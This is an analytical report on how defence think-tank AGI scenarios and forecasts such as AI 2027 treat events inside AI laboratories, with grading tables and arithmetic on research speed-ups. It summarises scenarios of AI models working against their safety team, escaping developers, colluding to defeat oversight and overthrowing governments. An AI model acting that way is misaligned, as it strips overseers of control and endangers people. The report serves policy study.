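# What happens inside frontier AI laboratories, and its absence from national-security AGI scenarios

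## Two kinds of AGI scenario, and where each puts the decisive events

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to perform any intellectual task that a human can. Two groups have published detailed accounts of how it might arrive and what would follow. One works at defence and foreign-policy think tanks and writes for governments. The other is made up of AI-safety forecasters, who try to predict the course of AI because they fear that people will lose control of it. Both groups think AGI could upset the balance between the United States and China, but the think-tank writers place the decisive events mostly between governments, while the forecasters place them mostly inside one or two companies.

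*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) uses the definition of AGI given above. It comes from RAND, an American research organisation with a long record in military planning. Other reports define AGI differently. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, requires only human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026), from Canada's Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), requires human-level proficiency in most or all relevant cognitive capabilities, and describes a virtual worker who can do any job done at a computer. Artificial superintelligence, the level beyond AGI, is AI that far outperforms people in every field.

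A frontier laboratory is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable AI models. Its main physical resource is compute, the computing power it needs to train and run models, which comes mostly from specialised chips. Forecasters measure the compute used to train a model in floating-point operations, meaning additions and multiplications. They measure a company's hardware by the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25 operations and gives its fictional company the equivalent of 2.5 million H100s by late 2025.

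### Scenario sets and tabletop exercises

A scenario set is a group of contrasting futures that planners use to test their plans. Each future rests on stated assumptions, and none is meant as a prediction. Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe the approach as asking what would follow if each future happened, while temporarily setting aside the question of what is most likely.

Their scenarios grew out of a one-day workshop that CIGI held with Canada's Privy Council Office in March 2025 for about 30 security officials, AI researchers and people from industry. The scenarios vary three uncertainties: how fast AI capabilities grow (five settings), whether people can control the systems (two) and how many developers are at the frontier (three). They wrote up five of the 30 possible combinations, leaning towards the extreme ones because planners tend to neglect them. They acknowledge that anything outside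 the three uncertainties mostly stays at some unstated value or drops out. The variables they set aside include the relative power of governments and companies over strategic decisions about AI.

Every scenario set has this limit. Pavel and colleagues derive their eight scenarios from two axes, how concentrated AGI development is and whom it empowers. CNAS assumes a world in which AGI is imminent or already exists, without explaining that fact or letting it vary. Its analysis follows Washington and Beijing through four phases, from when both are pursuing AGI to when both have it, and uses no narrative scenarios.

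In a tabletop exercise, participants decide what to do as a crisis unfolds in one such future. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise at RAND in which participants, chaired by a simulated National Security Advisor, had to recommend a course of action to the President. In the first turn, they read intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company asked for government support because it had crossed a performance threshold that it claimed was AGI. Participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what each of them meant by AGI.

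Who appears in a scenario depends on whom it is written for. Mitre and Predd say in *On the Geopolitics of AGI* that RAND's work on the subject, which began as an initiative in December 2023, addresses the key question of how the US government should respond to the possible emergence of AGI. A scenario written to answer that question has to include a President, an intelligence service and a rival state, but there is less obvious reason for it to include a company's research meetings.

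### Assumption-based planning

RAND also has a method for finding out what a plan leaves unsaid. Assumption-based planning grew up in a military setting, and it starts from a plan that somebody has already made. Dewar, in *Assumption-Based Planning*, a book of 2002, sets out five steps:

1. List the assumptions in the plan.
2. Pick out those that are both load-bearing (the plan's success rests on them) and vulnerable (plausible events could overturn them).
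3. Choose signposts, events or thresholds that show such an assumption to be failing.
4. Take shaping actions, which help the assumption to hold.
5. Take hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

Dewar's running example is dinner for two on a restaurant patio. A forecast of rain is a signpost, phoning ahead for the table is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's car in case one's own breaks down is a hedge. He also gives a military example from 1987, when analysts using the method noticed that a proposed doctrine assumed the United States would keep its lead in sophisticated long-range weapons. The assumption was reasonable but unstated, and once the analysts pointed it out, its writers changed the doctrine to address it.

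Pavel and colleagues say this method inspired theirs, though they use it loosely. With no existing plan to analyze, they imagine a future, then list the assumptions that would have to hold for it to come about.

Applied more strictly, the method gives a way to judge whether a scenario is at fault for leaving out the laboratory. Suppose a government's plan for the day after AGI arrives assumes that officials will know which day that is. If a company could have such a system for months before anyone in government understood what it was, the assumption is load-bearing and perhaps vulnerable. Some of its signposts would then be inside the company, such as a model that staff use daily but nobody outside has seen, or a jump in the share of research that AI systems do. Dewar also warns that no planner can list every way a plan might fail, so an omission from a scenario set is a fault only if it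 hides a load-bearing and vulnerable assumption.

### *AI 2027* and its forerunner

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) is the forerunner among the forecasts. Its second part concerns the "intelligence explosion", a period of self-reinforcing progress in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Among the think-tank writers, Pavel and colleagues cite it on the intelligence explosion, and Cass-Beggs and da Mota cite it on the possibility that governments will nationalise the frontier companies or force them to merge.

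Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean wrote *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published on 3 April 2025. Kokotajlo founded the project after he broke with his employer, OpenAI, in mid-2024. Lifland ranks first in RAND's own forecasting initiative, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, so the two groups are less separate than their publications suggest. The five writers started from the present, repeatedly asked what would happen next, and discarded the draft and began again many times. The result is one continuous story with two endings. They admit that much of it is guesswork, but it is their guess at what will happen, whereas a scenario set is never presented as one.

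The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company some months ahead of its rivals. OpenBrain builds AI systems that are especially good at AI research and uses each one to develop the next. In January 2027 it has a model, Agent-2, that could probably survive on its own if it escaped, and the company doesn't release it. About 200 employees and 50 officials know what Agent-2 can do. Chinese spies also know, and they soon steal it. By March its successor, Agent-3, has taken over the coding, and by June most of the human staff can no longer contribute anything useful. In July OpenBrain releases a cheaper, weaker version to the public. In September Agent-4 does AI research better than any human, but the safety team sees signs that it is working against them and asks the leadership to shelve it. The leadership hesitates because the Chinese are only two months behind, and an insider leaks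 the team's memo to the press. Officials then join the company's leaders on a committee to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. In one ending they keep using it, and a later AI kills everyone. In the other they slow down, and a small group of executives and officials ends up in control of a superintelligence.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that actual progress on the scenario's measurable predictions was roughly 65% as fast as the scenario described. But by the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo had moved his median date for automated coding up from late 2029 to mid-2028.

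### Inside the laboratory

*AI 2027* has no shortage of states. Beijing concentrates its chips in one vast site, the Pentagon draws up plans to strike Chinese datacentres, and diplomats wonder what an arms-control treaty for AI would look like. But for most of the story the governments are reacting to something that OpenBrain has already done. Four variables inside the company do most of the work:

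- Automated AI research is AI systems doing the coding, experiments and analysis that produce better AI systems.
- Internal deployment is the use of a model within the company that built it, whether or not the public ever gets it.
- Compute allocation is the company's division of its compute among training, experiments, customers, internal AI workers and safety work.
- Small deciding groups are the few executives, sometimes with a few officials, who choose whether to use a model, hold it back or release it.

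These four quantities matter to governments because of a fifth, the detection lag, which is the time between an important event inside a laboratory and a government learning of it. With no lag, officials could at least respond to each event as it happened, but if the lag is long, they may be considering options that the company's actions have already ruled out.

The same lag also hides more progress as research gets faster. If AI help makes progress run *m* times as fast as it would with human researchers alone, a lag of *L* months hides *m* × *L* months of progress at the old rate. At four times the speed, a three-month lag hides a year of progress. AI 2027 makes a similar argument about the public in its summary. It estimates that the public is already months behind what the companies have internally, and expects the same few months to become a huge gap once AI systems automate the research.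 In its story, OpenBrain has promised to share models with Britain's AI safety institute before deployment, but it counts only external deployment, so the British government remains uninformed despite the agreement.

Alexander, speaking for himself and not his co-authors, goes further in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. He thinks that if things move this fast, neither legislation nor a grassroots campaign will arrive in time, and safety will depend on the company's leadership, on its alignment team (the people who try to give AI systems the intended goals) and on how loudly ordinary employees object. He grants that national-security officials would also have a chance to object, but doubts they would take it. RAND starts from nearly the opposite view, that the interesting decision belongs to the government.

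### The claim

This report examines whether defence and foreign-policy scenario sets largely omit these laboratory variables, and whether the omission matters. The two questions need separate evidence.

Reading the scenario sets can settle the first half of the claim, by showing whether each variable appears and whether it varies or is merely stipulated. A sweeping version of the claim already looks doubtful. Cass-Beggs and da Mota name the automation of AI research as a possible cause of their faster trajectories, and they call for safeguards against a chief executive and a few allies taking control of a company's AI systems. Outside the defence field, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), most of them at the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, wrote five scenarios that include a rapid takeoff driven by self-improving AI and a consolidation of corporate power. Their set shows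 at least that such scenarios can include the laboratory. Pavel and colleagues mention both Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo on their first page and chose to do something broader, so ignorance would not explain an omission there.

The second half is about the real world, and *AI 2027* can't supply the evidence for it because *AI 2027* is a story built around a company, so events inside the company decide the outcome. The evidence has to come from real laboratories: whether AI speeds up their research and by how much, how long they use models before releasing them, how they allocate compute, who makes the decisions, and how late governments find out. With that evidence, we would still have to make a harder judgement about whether a planner who knew all this would choose differently.

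A set of scenarios can safely leave out the laboratory if the right advice for a world with AGI is the same however AGI came about. CNAS's choice to stipulate AGI makes most sense if something like that is true. But CNAS also allows that its four phases might blur together if the emergence of AGI is neither discrete nor observable, and that this would affect policymakers' calculations. Whether AGI's emergence is observable, and by whom, depends a good deal on what the laboratory shows outsiders.

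## What the defence scenario sets say about AI laboratories

Whether defence planners omit AI laboratories depends on how much must be missing to count as an omission. Analysts can explain automated AI research in their background pages and then write eight scenarios in which it plays little part. An official who works only from the scenarios will never have to think about it, even though the analysts knew about it.

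### Four grades of "missing"

For each of the five laboratory variables (automated AI research, internal deployment, compute allocation, small deciding groups and detection lag), a scenario set can earn one of four grades:

- Absent: the writers never bring the variable up.
- Mentioned: they bring it up, perhaps in a background chapter, a footnote or a recommendation, but nothing that happens in a scenario depends on it.
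- Stipulated: events in a scenario depend on it, but the writers fix it as a fact, without explaining it or letting it differ.
- Varied: it takes different values in different scenarios, or players can change it, and the outcome changes as a result.

To repeat the check, a reader can search the document for the variable under all its usual names, note which hits fall inside a scenario, delete the sentences containing those hits, and reread the story. If the story still makes sense, the scenario only mentions the variable. If it doesn't, the grade is at least "stipulated", and it rises to "varied" if another scenario in the set gives the variable a different value and ends differently because of it.

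A scenario set doesn't cover a variable just by covering a similar one. Export controls affect how many chips a country has, not how a company divides the chips it owns, and a market with only a few companies is different from a company in which only a few people decide. A summary can show that a set includes a variable, but it may omit others that the full set includes, so no set is marked "absent" on the basis of a summary alone.

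The grades are based on one reading of public documents, and none of the scenario writers has endorsed them. A more generous reader would raise a few of the grades by one step.

### One sentence in eight scenarios

RAND's newsletter of 8 July 2025, *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, announced the eight scenarios by Pavel and colleagues. The scenarios are arranged on a grid with two axes, centralisation and who gains.

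| | The United States gains | Its adversaries gain | Both lose power | Development halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several actors race closely | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| One actor leads | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

Neither axis measures anything inside a laboratory. Centralisation is a count of actors, which may be states, coalitions or companies. Pavel and colleagues chose it partly because interviewees kept raising it and partly because policy can change it. Export controls on chips, for example, affect how many large computing clusters exist. That's a sensible way to choose a variable for policymakers, though it favours policy tools that governments already know how to use.

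The authors first drafted a smaller set of scenarios about whether governance of AGI succeeds or fails, and tested it in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, some of them former policymakers. They then revised the drafts into the final eight. They acknowledge that they chose scenarios for their impact rather than their probability, that the set doesn't cover every future, and that any blind spots among the interviewees may have carried over. Most of the interviewees were AI experts, and the authors worry that this tilted the scenarios towards technical matters, though very little of the technical material concerns how a laboratory works.

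Automated AI research drives the plot in one scenario, The AGI Coup, in which companies race to build superhuman AI. In a single sentence, the companies put AI systems to work on AI research, capabilities grow rapidly, and the resulting systems are clearly superhuman. Pavel and colleagues don't estimate the speed-up or how long this period lasts. But that sentence is the story's only explanation of how the machines became so capable, so automated research counts as "stipulated".

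The idea comes up twice more, outside the story. In their background pages, the authors report that many people in the industry expect an "intelligence explosion", which they describe as an exponential acceleration of innovation across many fields. Aschenbrenner's narrower idea of self-reinforcing AI research appears only in a footnote. In discussing the assumptions behind The AGI Coup, they also describe companies' plans to have AI systems design and oversee more advanced ones. They warn that errors in this process could compound and leave the companies with highly capable but unreliable systems.

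The gap matters most in The New '90s. In that scenario, American companies build AGI in close partnership with the government, which decides to control development directly because AI turns out to favour attackers over defenders. Foreign rivals reach the same systems more than a year later. American AGIs then speed up materials science, biology and additive manufacturing, but Pavel and colleagues don't have them speed up AI research. They suggest that America could be ahead because export controls work, because tight security prevents theft, or because rivals can't find a technical route around their shortage of chips. But if the leader's AI systems were also doing its AI research, the lead might widen even without export controls, and a planner would want to know which kind of lead the scenario describes.

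In The AGI Coup, AI systems carry out the coup. The scenario rests on four assumptions: capable AIs can acquire goals that conflict with humanity's interests, human oversight and technical safeguards fail to stop them, the systems can collude, and together they can overthrow governments. Pavel and colleagues "do not attempt to identify how an AI coup might happen", and a footnote refers readers to *AI 2027* for a more detailed example of collusion. This is the one scenario where events inside the companies decide everything, yet readers have to go to the forecasters for the details. The companies in The AGI Coup are hasty because cautious competitors fall behind, and no executive or official faces a choice about whether to carry on.

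Compute comes up often, always as something that countries and industries have. In various scenarios it is a barrier to entry, is a target for export controls, or sits in data centres that a treaty opens to international monitoring. No company decides how to divide its compute between customers and research, so compute allocation is absent. Internal deployment barely qualifies as "mentioned", because the sentence on AI research implies that developers use their own systems, but nothing in the scenario implies that they have systems the public lacks.

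The study does give a fair amount of attention to the relationship between AI companies and the state. One interview question describes a world in which the private sector leads and the US government "largely struggles to understand or influence the development of AI". Another supposes that the government takes over development, for instance by nationalising compute. Interviewees doubted that states could keep pace with the companies, and many raised the risks of AGI development in mostly private hands. The conclusion lists the relationship between states and private industry as one of six factors that shape the outcome. This relationship varies across the scenarios, from direct government control in The New '90s to a handful of barely supervised companies in The AGI Coup.

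But this is a relationship between a government and an industry, and the few people who decide inside a company never appear. The interview question didn't lead to a scenario either, as none of the eight is about a government that can't tell what its own companies are doing. The closest is The Corked Bottle, in which Washington and Beijing both skirt a treaty that restricts AGI, and each watches the other for signs of cheating, such as scientific breakthroughs or a sudden change in economic growth. Detection matters there, but as a problem between states. This report therefore rates small deciding groups as "absent" and detection lag as "mentioned", the latter because of the interview question.

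RAND's analysts have written about self-improving AI elsewhere. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre and Predd, February 2025) covers sudden "wonder weapons", shifts in the balance of power, amateurs who can build weapons of mass destruction, artificial entities with agency, and instability. It analyses self-improvement outside any scenario. A careful reader can learn from the analysis, but it doesn't require anyone to decide how to respond.

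### Exercises that start the day after

RAND's tabletop exercises do put people in that position. Girven, introducing the "Day After AGI" series for RAND, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in its first year and more than 1,400 hours of play, or about 13 players in each two-hour run. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds. RAND's reports on three of the scenarios (Two Moonshots, Robot Insurgency and Viral Uplift) cover 20 runs in total, so the public record is only a sample of the games played. Girven also names Cyber Surprise as a scenario due for a report, but it can't be graded from its title alone.

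*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format of the exercise. Ten to 16 people play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the President in a crisis, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The players need no preparation. An expert briefs them on intelligence reports and public information, then they ask questions and discuss what to recommend. In the second turn the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they repeat the process. Notetakers record the judgements on which the discussion depended, the capabilities players wished the government had, and the ready-made response plans ("playbooks") they wished somebody had written.

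The four runs of Robot Insurgency had 50 participants, of whom seven were current or former government principals, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The officials came from the departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence agencies. Nobody plays a laboratory (RAND has a separate Business and Civil Society exercise), so the players hear about anything a company does as news.

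The game is set 12 to 18 months from the present, and players must also assume that technology and geopolitics haven't changed significantly by then, except where the scenario specifies a change. RAND chose the short horizon because AI improves so quickly. But if AI systems had sped up AI research several times over, the technology could change a great deal in 18 months. This is the possibility forecasters care about most, and the rule prevents players from assuming it unless the scenario includes it.

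RAND's designers begin the exercises at the crisis because they think AGI's effects are so large and so uncertain that the government is unlikely to deal with them mainly through policies made in advance. They think American policy will more likely develop through crises, so it makes sense to rehearse them. On that view, months of unseen progress in a laboratory matter only if they change what officials can do once the crisis arrives. This reasoning is coherent, but it fits less well with the runs in which the facilitator asks players to work backwards and consider what could have prevented the crisis. To answer that, players need to know what happened in the laboratory beforehand, which the format leaves out.

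Of the defence scenarios, Two Moonshots comes closest to making a laboratory a character. In this exercise, China starts a crash programme to reach AGI, and an American company then asks Washington for help, claiming to have already reached it. Each turn depends on a technical claim, and Predd and colleagues report that the players saw a need to judge whether such claims were true.

They also debated what was holding American companies back. They often recommended more capital investment and looser energy regulation, and some wanted to give laboratories access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. A government can provide all of these from outside the laboratories. They then debated what would happen to American security if China reached AGI first, and whether the advantage of being first would last.

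Their answers to that question determined most of their other positions. Players who thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response that would bypass the government's normal procedures, and they more seriously considered options that might destabilise relations with China. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to slow the Chinese programme or speed up the American one. Those who put safety first were willing to give up some of America's lead in return for an understanding with Beijing.

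The players said they lacked mostly knowledge. They wanted the government to understand frontier AI at home and abroad, be able to assess quickly whether AGI gives a durable advantage, and have a settled way of working with the companies. Girven's list of common themes adds credible technical verification and the ability to act when time is short.

The company already has much of this information, or could get it more easily than anyone else. Its staff know how their system performed on internal tests, how long they have been using it, and whether it is helping them build the next one. In Two Moonshots the company contacts the government because it wants something, but a company that wanted to be left alone might have waited. The scenario therefore fixes the detection lag at whatever suited the company, and the players never find out how their options would have differed if they had known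 six months earlier. Under the rule, this counts as "stipulated".

The same evidence arguably counts in RAND's favour. Officials played a scenario with no view into the laboratory and came out asking for one, which is what a good exercise should achieve. I find this mostly persuasive as an argument against the idea that leaving the laboratory out simply misleads people. But "understand frontier AI" is a very general request, and an official who has never met the idea of internal deployment won't think to ask how long the staff have been using the model.

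Mitre and Predd, who run the initiative behind the exercises, might reply that the threshold matters less than the players supposed. They describe the threshold to AGI as unknown and potentially unknowable, and they expect increasingly advanced AI to transform economies and militaries whenever a company crosses it. If they are right, the announcement in Two Moonshots is partly a device to prompt discussion. But if nobody can recognise the threshold, officials have even more need to follow progress continuously, because they can't rely on any single announcement for the information they need.

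Robot Insurgency is set further from the laboratory. In the first turn, an enormous cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure, and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in game time, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried it out and are spreading through systems worldwide, taking over factories and other targets. The agents' motives are unknown. In all four runs, the discussion centred on who was responsible, because the right response depended on the culprit, and the responses were incompatible. Players thought an attack by China would be an act of war that might require mobilising to pre-empt a move in the Taiwan Strait. An attack by terrorists would call for an international coalition, preferably including China. If the attacker was a rogue AI, Washington would have to cooperate quickly with Beijing to lock down networks.

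Players asked for a way to trace AI agents to their origin or owner and to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. They noted that AI expertise is concentrated in private companies, that the laboratories' capabilities might exceed the government's, and that the government would depend on network owners for information. This report therefore rates detection lag as "mentioned", but no higher, because the week's delay concerns an attack in the outside world. The scenario doesn't cover who built the agents or what their builders knew beforehand. If the agents had escaped from an American laboratory, its logs might have been the quickest way to settle the question that divided the players.

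Smith and colleagues plan further runs, some of which may let players analyse and attribute the attack rapidly. Comparing those runs with the original four would show whether earlier knowledge changes what officials recommend. RAND could easily use the same design to test the effect of detection lag, by varying how soon players learn of a company's internal progress.

The Viral Uplift scenario, on the other hand, seems to lose little by leaving the laboratory out. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Participants disagreed about whether AI fundamentally changes biological threats or merely adds to existing ones, and about whether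 to restrict AI models or target the people who might misuse them. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which a health ministry needs however the model was developed. A company's early knowledge of what its model could do would matter for preventing the pandemic, but much less for responding to it.

RAND has since used the format abroad. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises with senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND's European arm developed them with Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute. In each exercise, 15 to 20 officials played members of a cabinet, again reacting to a crisis as a government.

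### Which state has it, and how fast it came

*Superpowers and AGI*, published by CNAS on 27 August 2026, takes AGI as given and defines its four phases by which state has it. One state is on the cusp of AGI in the second phase and is the only one to have it in the third. The report opens with an assessment of how AGI could emerge, but its analysis of the phases treats the laboratory's work as already done.

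Describing a *state* as possessing AGI leaves out how the state would get it. Private companies lead AI development in the United States, as Pavel and colleagues also observe, so an American AGI would probably belong to a company first. The company's executives would know about it before the President did, and they would have to hand it over, share it or have it taken from them. On a strict reading of the phases, the country would move from being on the cusp of AGI to having it while its government did not have the system and perhaps did not know it existed.

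CNAS has a serious argument for looking beyond the laboratories. It argues that building AGI wouldn't automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because the state would still have to turn the technology into wealth, power and influence. This might sometimes fail altogether, and it would require AGI to perform valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. CNAS describes five mechanisms by which AGI could shift the balance: economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, large-scale misalignment or loss of control, and political after-effects. For economic growth and military power, a few months of secrecy in a laboratory may matter less than the years it takes an economy or an army to put AGI to use.

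The argument from slow conversion applies to most of CNAS's mechanisms but not to loss of control, the one for which the laboratory matters most. A system can escape its developers before any defence ministry buys it, and the staff who use it would be the first people in a position to notice.

CNAS's nine recommendations include developing a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and key performance thresholds for frontier systems. This would address detection lag, so CNAS is rated "mentioned" on that item. CNAS also recommends an exercise on when and how Washington might act against a Chinese AGI programme. The nine recommendations don't include an exercise on when Washington might intervene in an American company.

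The Canadian workshop treats one of the laboratory variables much more seriously. Cass-Beggs and da Mota start from the pace of progress. On their accelerating trajectory, AI reaches human level or beyond by 2030, possibly because developers increasingly use AI to automate research. On their exponential trajectory, many AGI systems run in parallel and enable still faster advances, until AI far surpasses people at most or all cognitive tasks. Three of the five scenarios they wrote up assume superintelligence. In Hypercompetition, two or more controllable superintelligences exist; in Hyperpower, only one does; and in Rogue ASI, at least one is beyond anyone's control. The other two scenarios, AI Stall and Precarious Precipice, stop short of AGI.

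The policy advice changes with the pace of AI progress. If AI stalls, governments should promote adoption and strengthen their cyber defences. At the precipice, they should manage economic disruption and coordinate regulation. Once superintelligence is possible, they should cooperate internationally to prevent war, to keep the technology serving humanity, or to stop anyone from building a system that nobody can control. I grade automated research as "varied" because it is one suggested cause of the faster trajectories, which call for different policies. The grade is borderline because speed is what varies directly between the scenarios, and the cause given for the accelerating path is qualified with "possibly".

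They also group the danger of a chief executive and allies taking control of AI systems with the same danger from a political or military faction or a single country. Small deciding groups are therefore rated "mentioned". The Hyperpower scenario could naturally develop the point, since a single company might control the single superintelligence, but its headline risk is "global tyranny" and the matching recommendation is addressed to states.

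Scenario planning methods do not exclude the laboratory. The Centre for Future Generations drew on RAND's work on emerging technology and Shell's energy scenarios to design its own set. Özcan and colleagues used morphological analysis, in which planners list the main parameters, give each a range of values and look for combinations that make sense together. Their five futures include plateaus in capability as well as a rapid takeoff driven by self-improving AI, so automated research differs between the futures and counts as "varied". The online version goes year by year and starts with the major AI companies' releases, so companies are among the actors from the beginning. Corporate power also consolidates in one future, although that concerns companies and not the few people inside them. The set is an exception to the pattern, but the Centre is not one of the institutions the claim is about.

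### The grades side by side

In the table, a dash means that the summary shows no sign of the variable, which isn't enough for "absent".

| Scenario set | Text graded | Automated AI research | Internal deployment | Compute allocation | Small deciding groups | Detection lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight scenarios (Pavel and colleagues) | Full report | Stipulated | Mentioned | Absent | Absent | Mentioned |
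| Two Moonshots (Predd and colleagues) | Summary | – | – | – | – | Stipulated |
| Robot Insurgency (Smith and colleagues) | Full report | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Mentioned |
| Viral Uplift (Shenk and colleagues) | Summary | – | – | – | – | – |
| Superpowers and AGI (CNAS) | Summary | – | – | – | – | Mentioned |
| AI National Security Scenarios (Cass-Beggs and da Mota) | Summary | Varied | – | – | Mentioned | – |
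| Advanced AI (Özcan and colleagues) | Summary | Varied | – | – | – | – |

Of the ten grades for the two full reports, six are "absent", three are "mentioned", one is "stipulated" and none are "varied". The summaries are weaker evidence, since the full text might earn a higher grade wherever a summary has a dash. These seven are also not exhaustive, since Cass-Beggs and da Mota cite several other scenario studies, including one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and most of RAND's exercise runs have no public report.

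With those cautions, "largely omit" is a fair description of RAND's published scenarios if it means that what happens inside a laboratory seldom changes the outcome. It shouldn't be taken to describe what RAND's analysts know. The phrase also doesn't fit the Canadian set's treatment of automated research, the variable the forecasters consider most important, so any general claim about defence scenarios needs to include that exception. The claim is best supported for compute allocation, which no set in the table treats as a company's own decision, and for internal deployment, which appears only once, by implication.

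No scenario set varies detection lag, yet players in Two Moonshots and Robot Insurgency kept asking for things that would shorten it, and CNAS recommends building one of them. Defence analysts have in effect discovered this variable by accident. The obvious next exercise would have some players learn of the company's breakthrough months before the others do.

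## AI systems that speed up AI research inside the laboratory

RAND's *The AGI Coup* covers the transition from automated AI research to superhuman systems in one sentence. Forecasters disagree about this transition. Some say it would take about a year, and others doubt it would happen at all without far more chips.

A laboratory improves its models largely by experiment. A researcher suggests a change to the way a model learns, and an engineer codes it and trains two small models, one with the change and one without. The researcher compares the two and decides what to try next. Changes that keep working go into bigger tests, and the best end up in the next large training run. AI models now write much of the code and can launch and monitor the runs. If this gets good ideas into the next model sooner, that model will be better than it would otherwise have been and can do more of the research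 on its successor.

In *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) divide AI research into implementing experiments and selecting them. They expect AI to master implementation first, because there is plenty of code to train on and it is fairly easy to check whether code works. Selecting experiments takes what they call research taste, a sense of which experiments are worth running and what the results imply. Taste is harder to train because there is less data and feedback comes slowly.

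Claims that AI "speeds up research" can mean several things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others. The most modest claim is that each researcher produces more. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that its engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. A bolder claim is that the company's models improve faster. The figure doesn't establish this, because the extra code may have been of little use or something else may have been holding research back.

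The boldest claim is that progress would keep accelerating even if the company stopped adding people and chips. Cunningham, of METR, which measures what AI models can do, and his co-authors call this "self-sustaining acceleration". According to The Decoder, Anthropic thinks it is on a path where efficiency keeps rising while people still set the direction, and treats full self-improvement as a separate possibility.

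### The arithmetic of partial automation

Suppose AI does a share *f* of the work *s* times as fast as people did, and the rest takes as long as before. A project that used to take one year now takes (1 − *f*) + *f*/*s* years, so the whole runs

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

times as fast. If AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast, the project takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 years, a speed-up of about 3.6. However fast the AI gets, the remaining 20% still takes 0.2 years, so the speed-up can never exceed 5.

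| Share of work automated | Speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | Speed-up if AI is 100 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Once 80% of the work is automated, automating another tenth of it speeds up research more than making the AI ten times faster again. The table also shows why a laboratory's progress might look unremarkable for a long time and then jump. With very fast AI, going from 50% to 80% automation raises the speed-up from 2 to about 5, while going from 90% to 99% raises it from 9 to 50.

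Under Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a process can speed up the whole only as far as the remaining parts allow. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic ran into this limit. As Claude wrote more code, the time people needed to review it became the constraint.

Kokotajlo and Lifland object that the formula is too pessimistic, because it holds only if each unit of progress always takes the same amount of work. If implementing experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI doesn't speed it up, the formula limits the overall speedup to 2x. But if AI chose experiments that taught researchers three times as much, the limit would rise to 6x without anyone coding faster. The objection is correct, but it depends on AI systems acquiring research taste, and there is less evidence for that than for their skill at coding.

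### The speed-ups in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* and its supplement use an "AI R&D progress multiplier", the number of weeks researchers would need without AI to make the progress they make in one week with it. The multiplier covers only software improvements, because the comparison holds compute roughly fixed. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that about half of past progress came from more compute, so they treat a fourfold speed-up in software progress as roughly doubling the overall rate of progress.

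| Date in the story | System | Speed-up in software progress |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Latest Agent-1 | 2 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 |
| August 2027 | Leading American systems | 25 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 |

The supplement gives slightly different speed-up figures for each milestone: 5x for a superhuman coder, 25x for a superhuman AI researcher, 250x for a superintelligent AI researcher, and 2,000x for artificial superintelligence.

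The superhuman coder is a workforce with 30 times as many coding agents as the company has human researchers, each working 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that coding then goes about 100 times faster, but researchers still have to wait for experiments to run and think about the results. They list how cheap, fast coding would help anyway and guess a multiplier for each:

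- The company can concentrate its chips on the most promising project, because the next experiment is ready as soon as the last one ends (1.5 to 3).
- It can design research around smaller experiments (1.2 to 2).
- It wastes less compute on bugs and on runs that have already failed (1.2 to 2).
- It can test more in each experiment (1.1 to 1.5).
- Identical copies share the same blind spots, which costs something (0.8 to 1).

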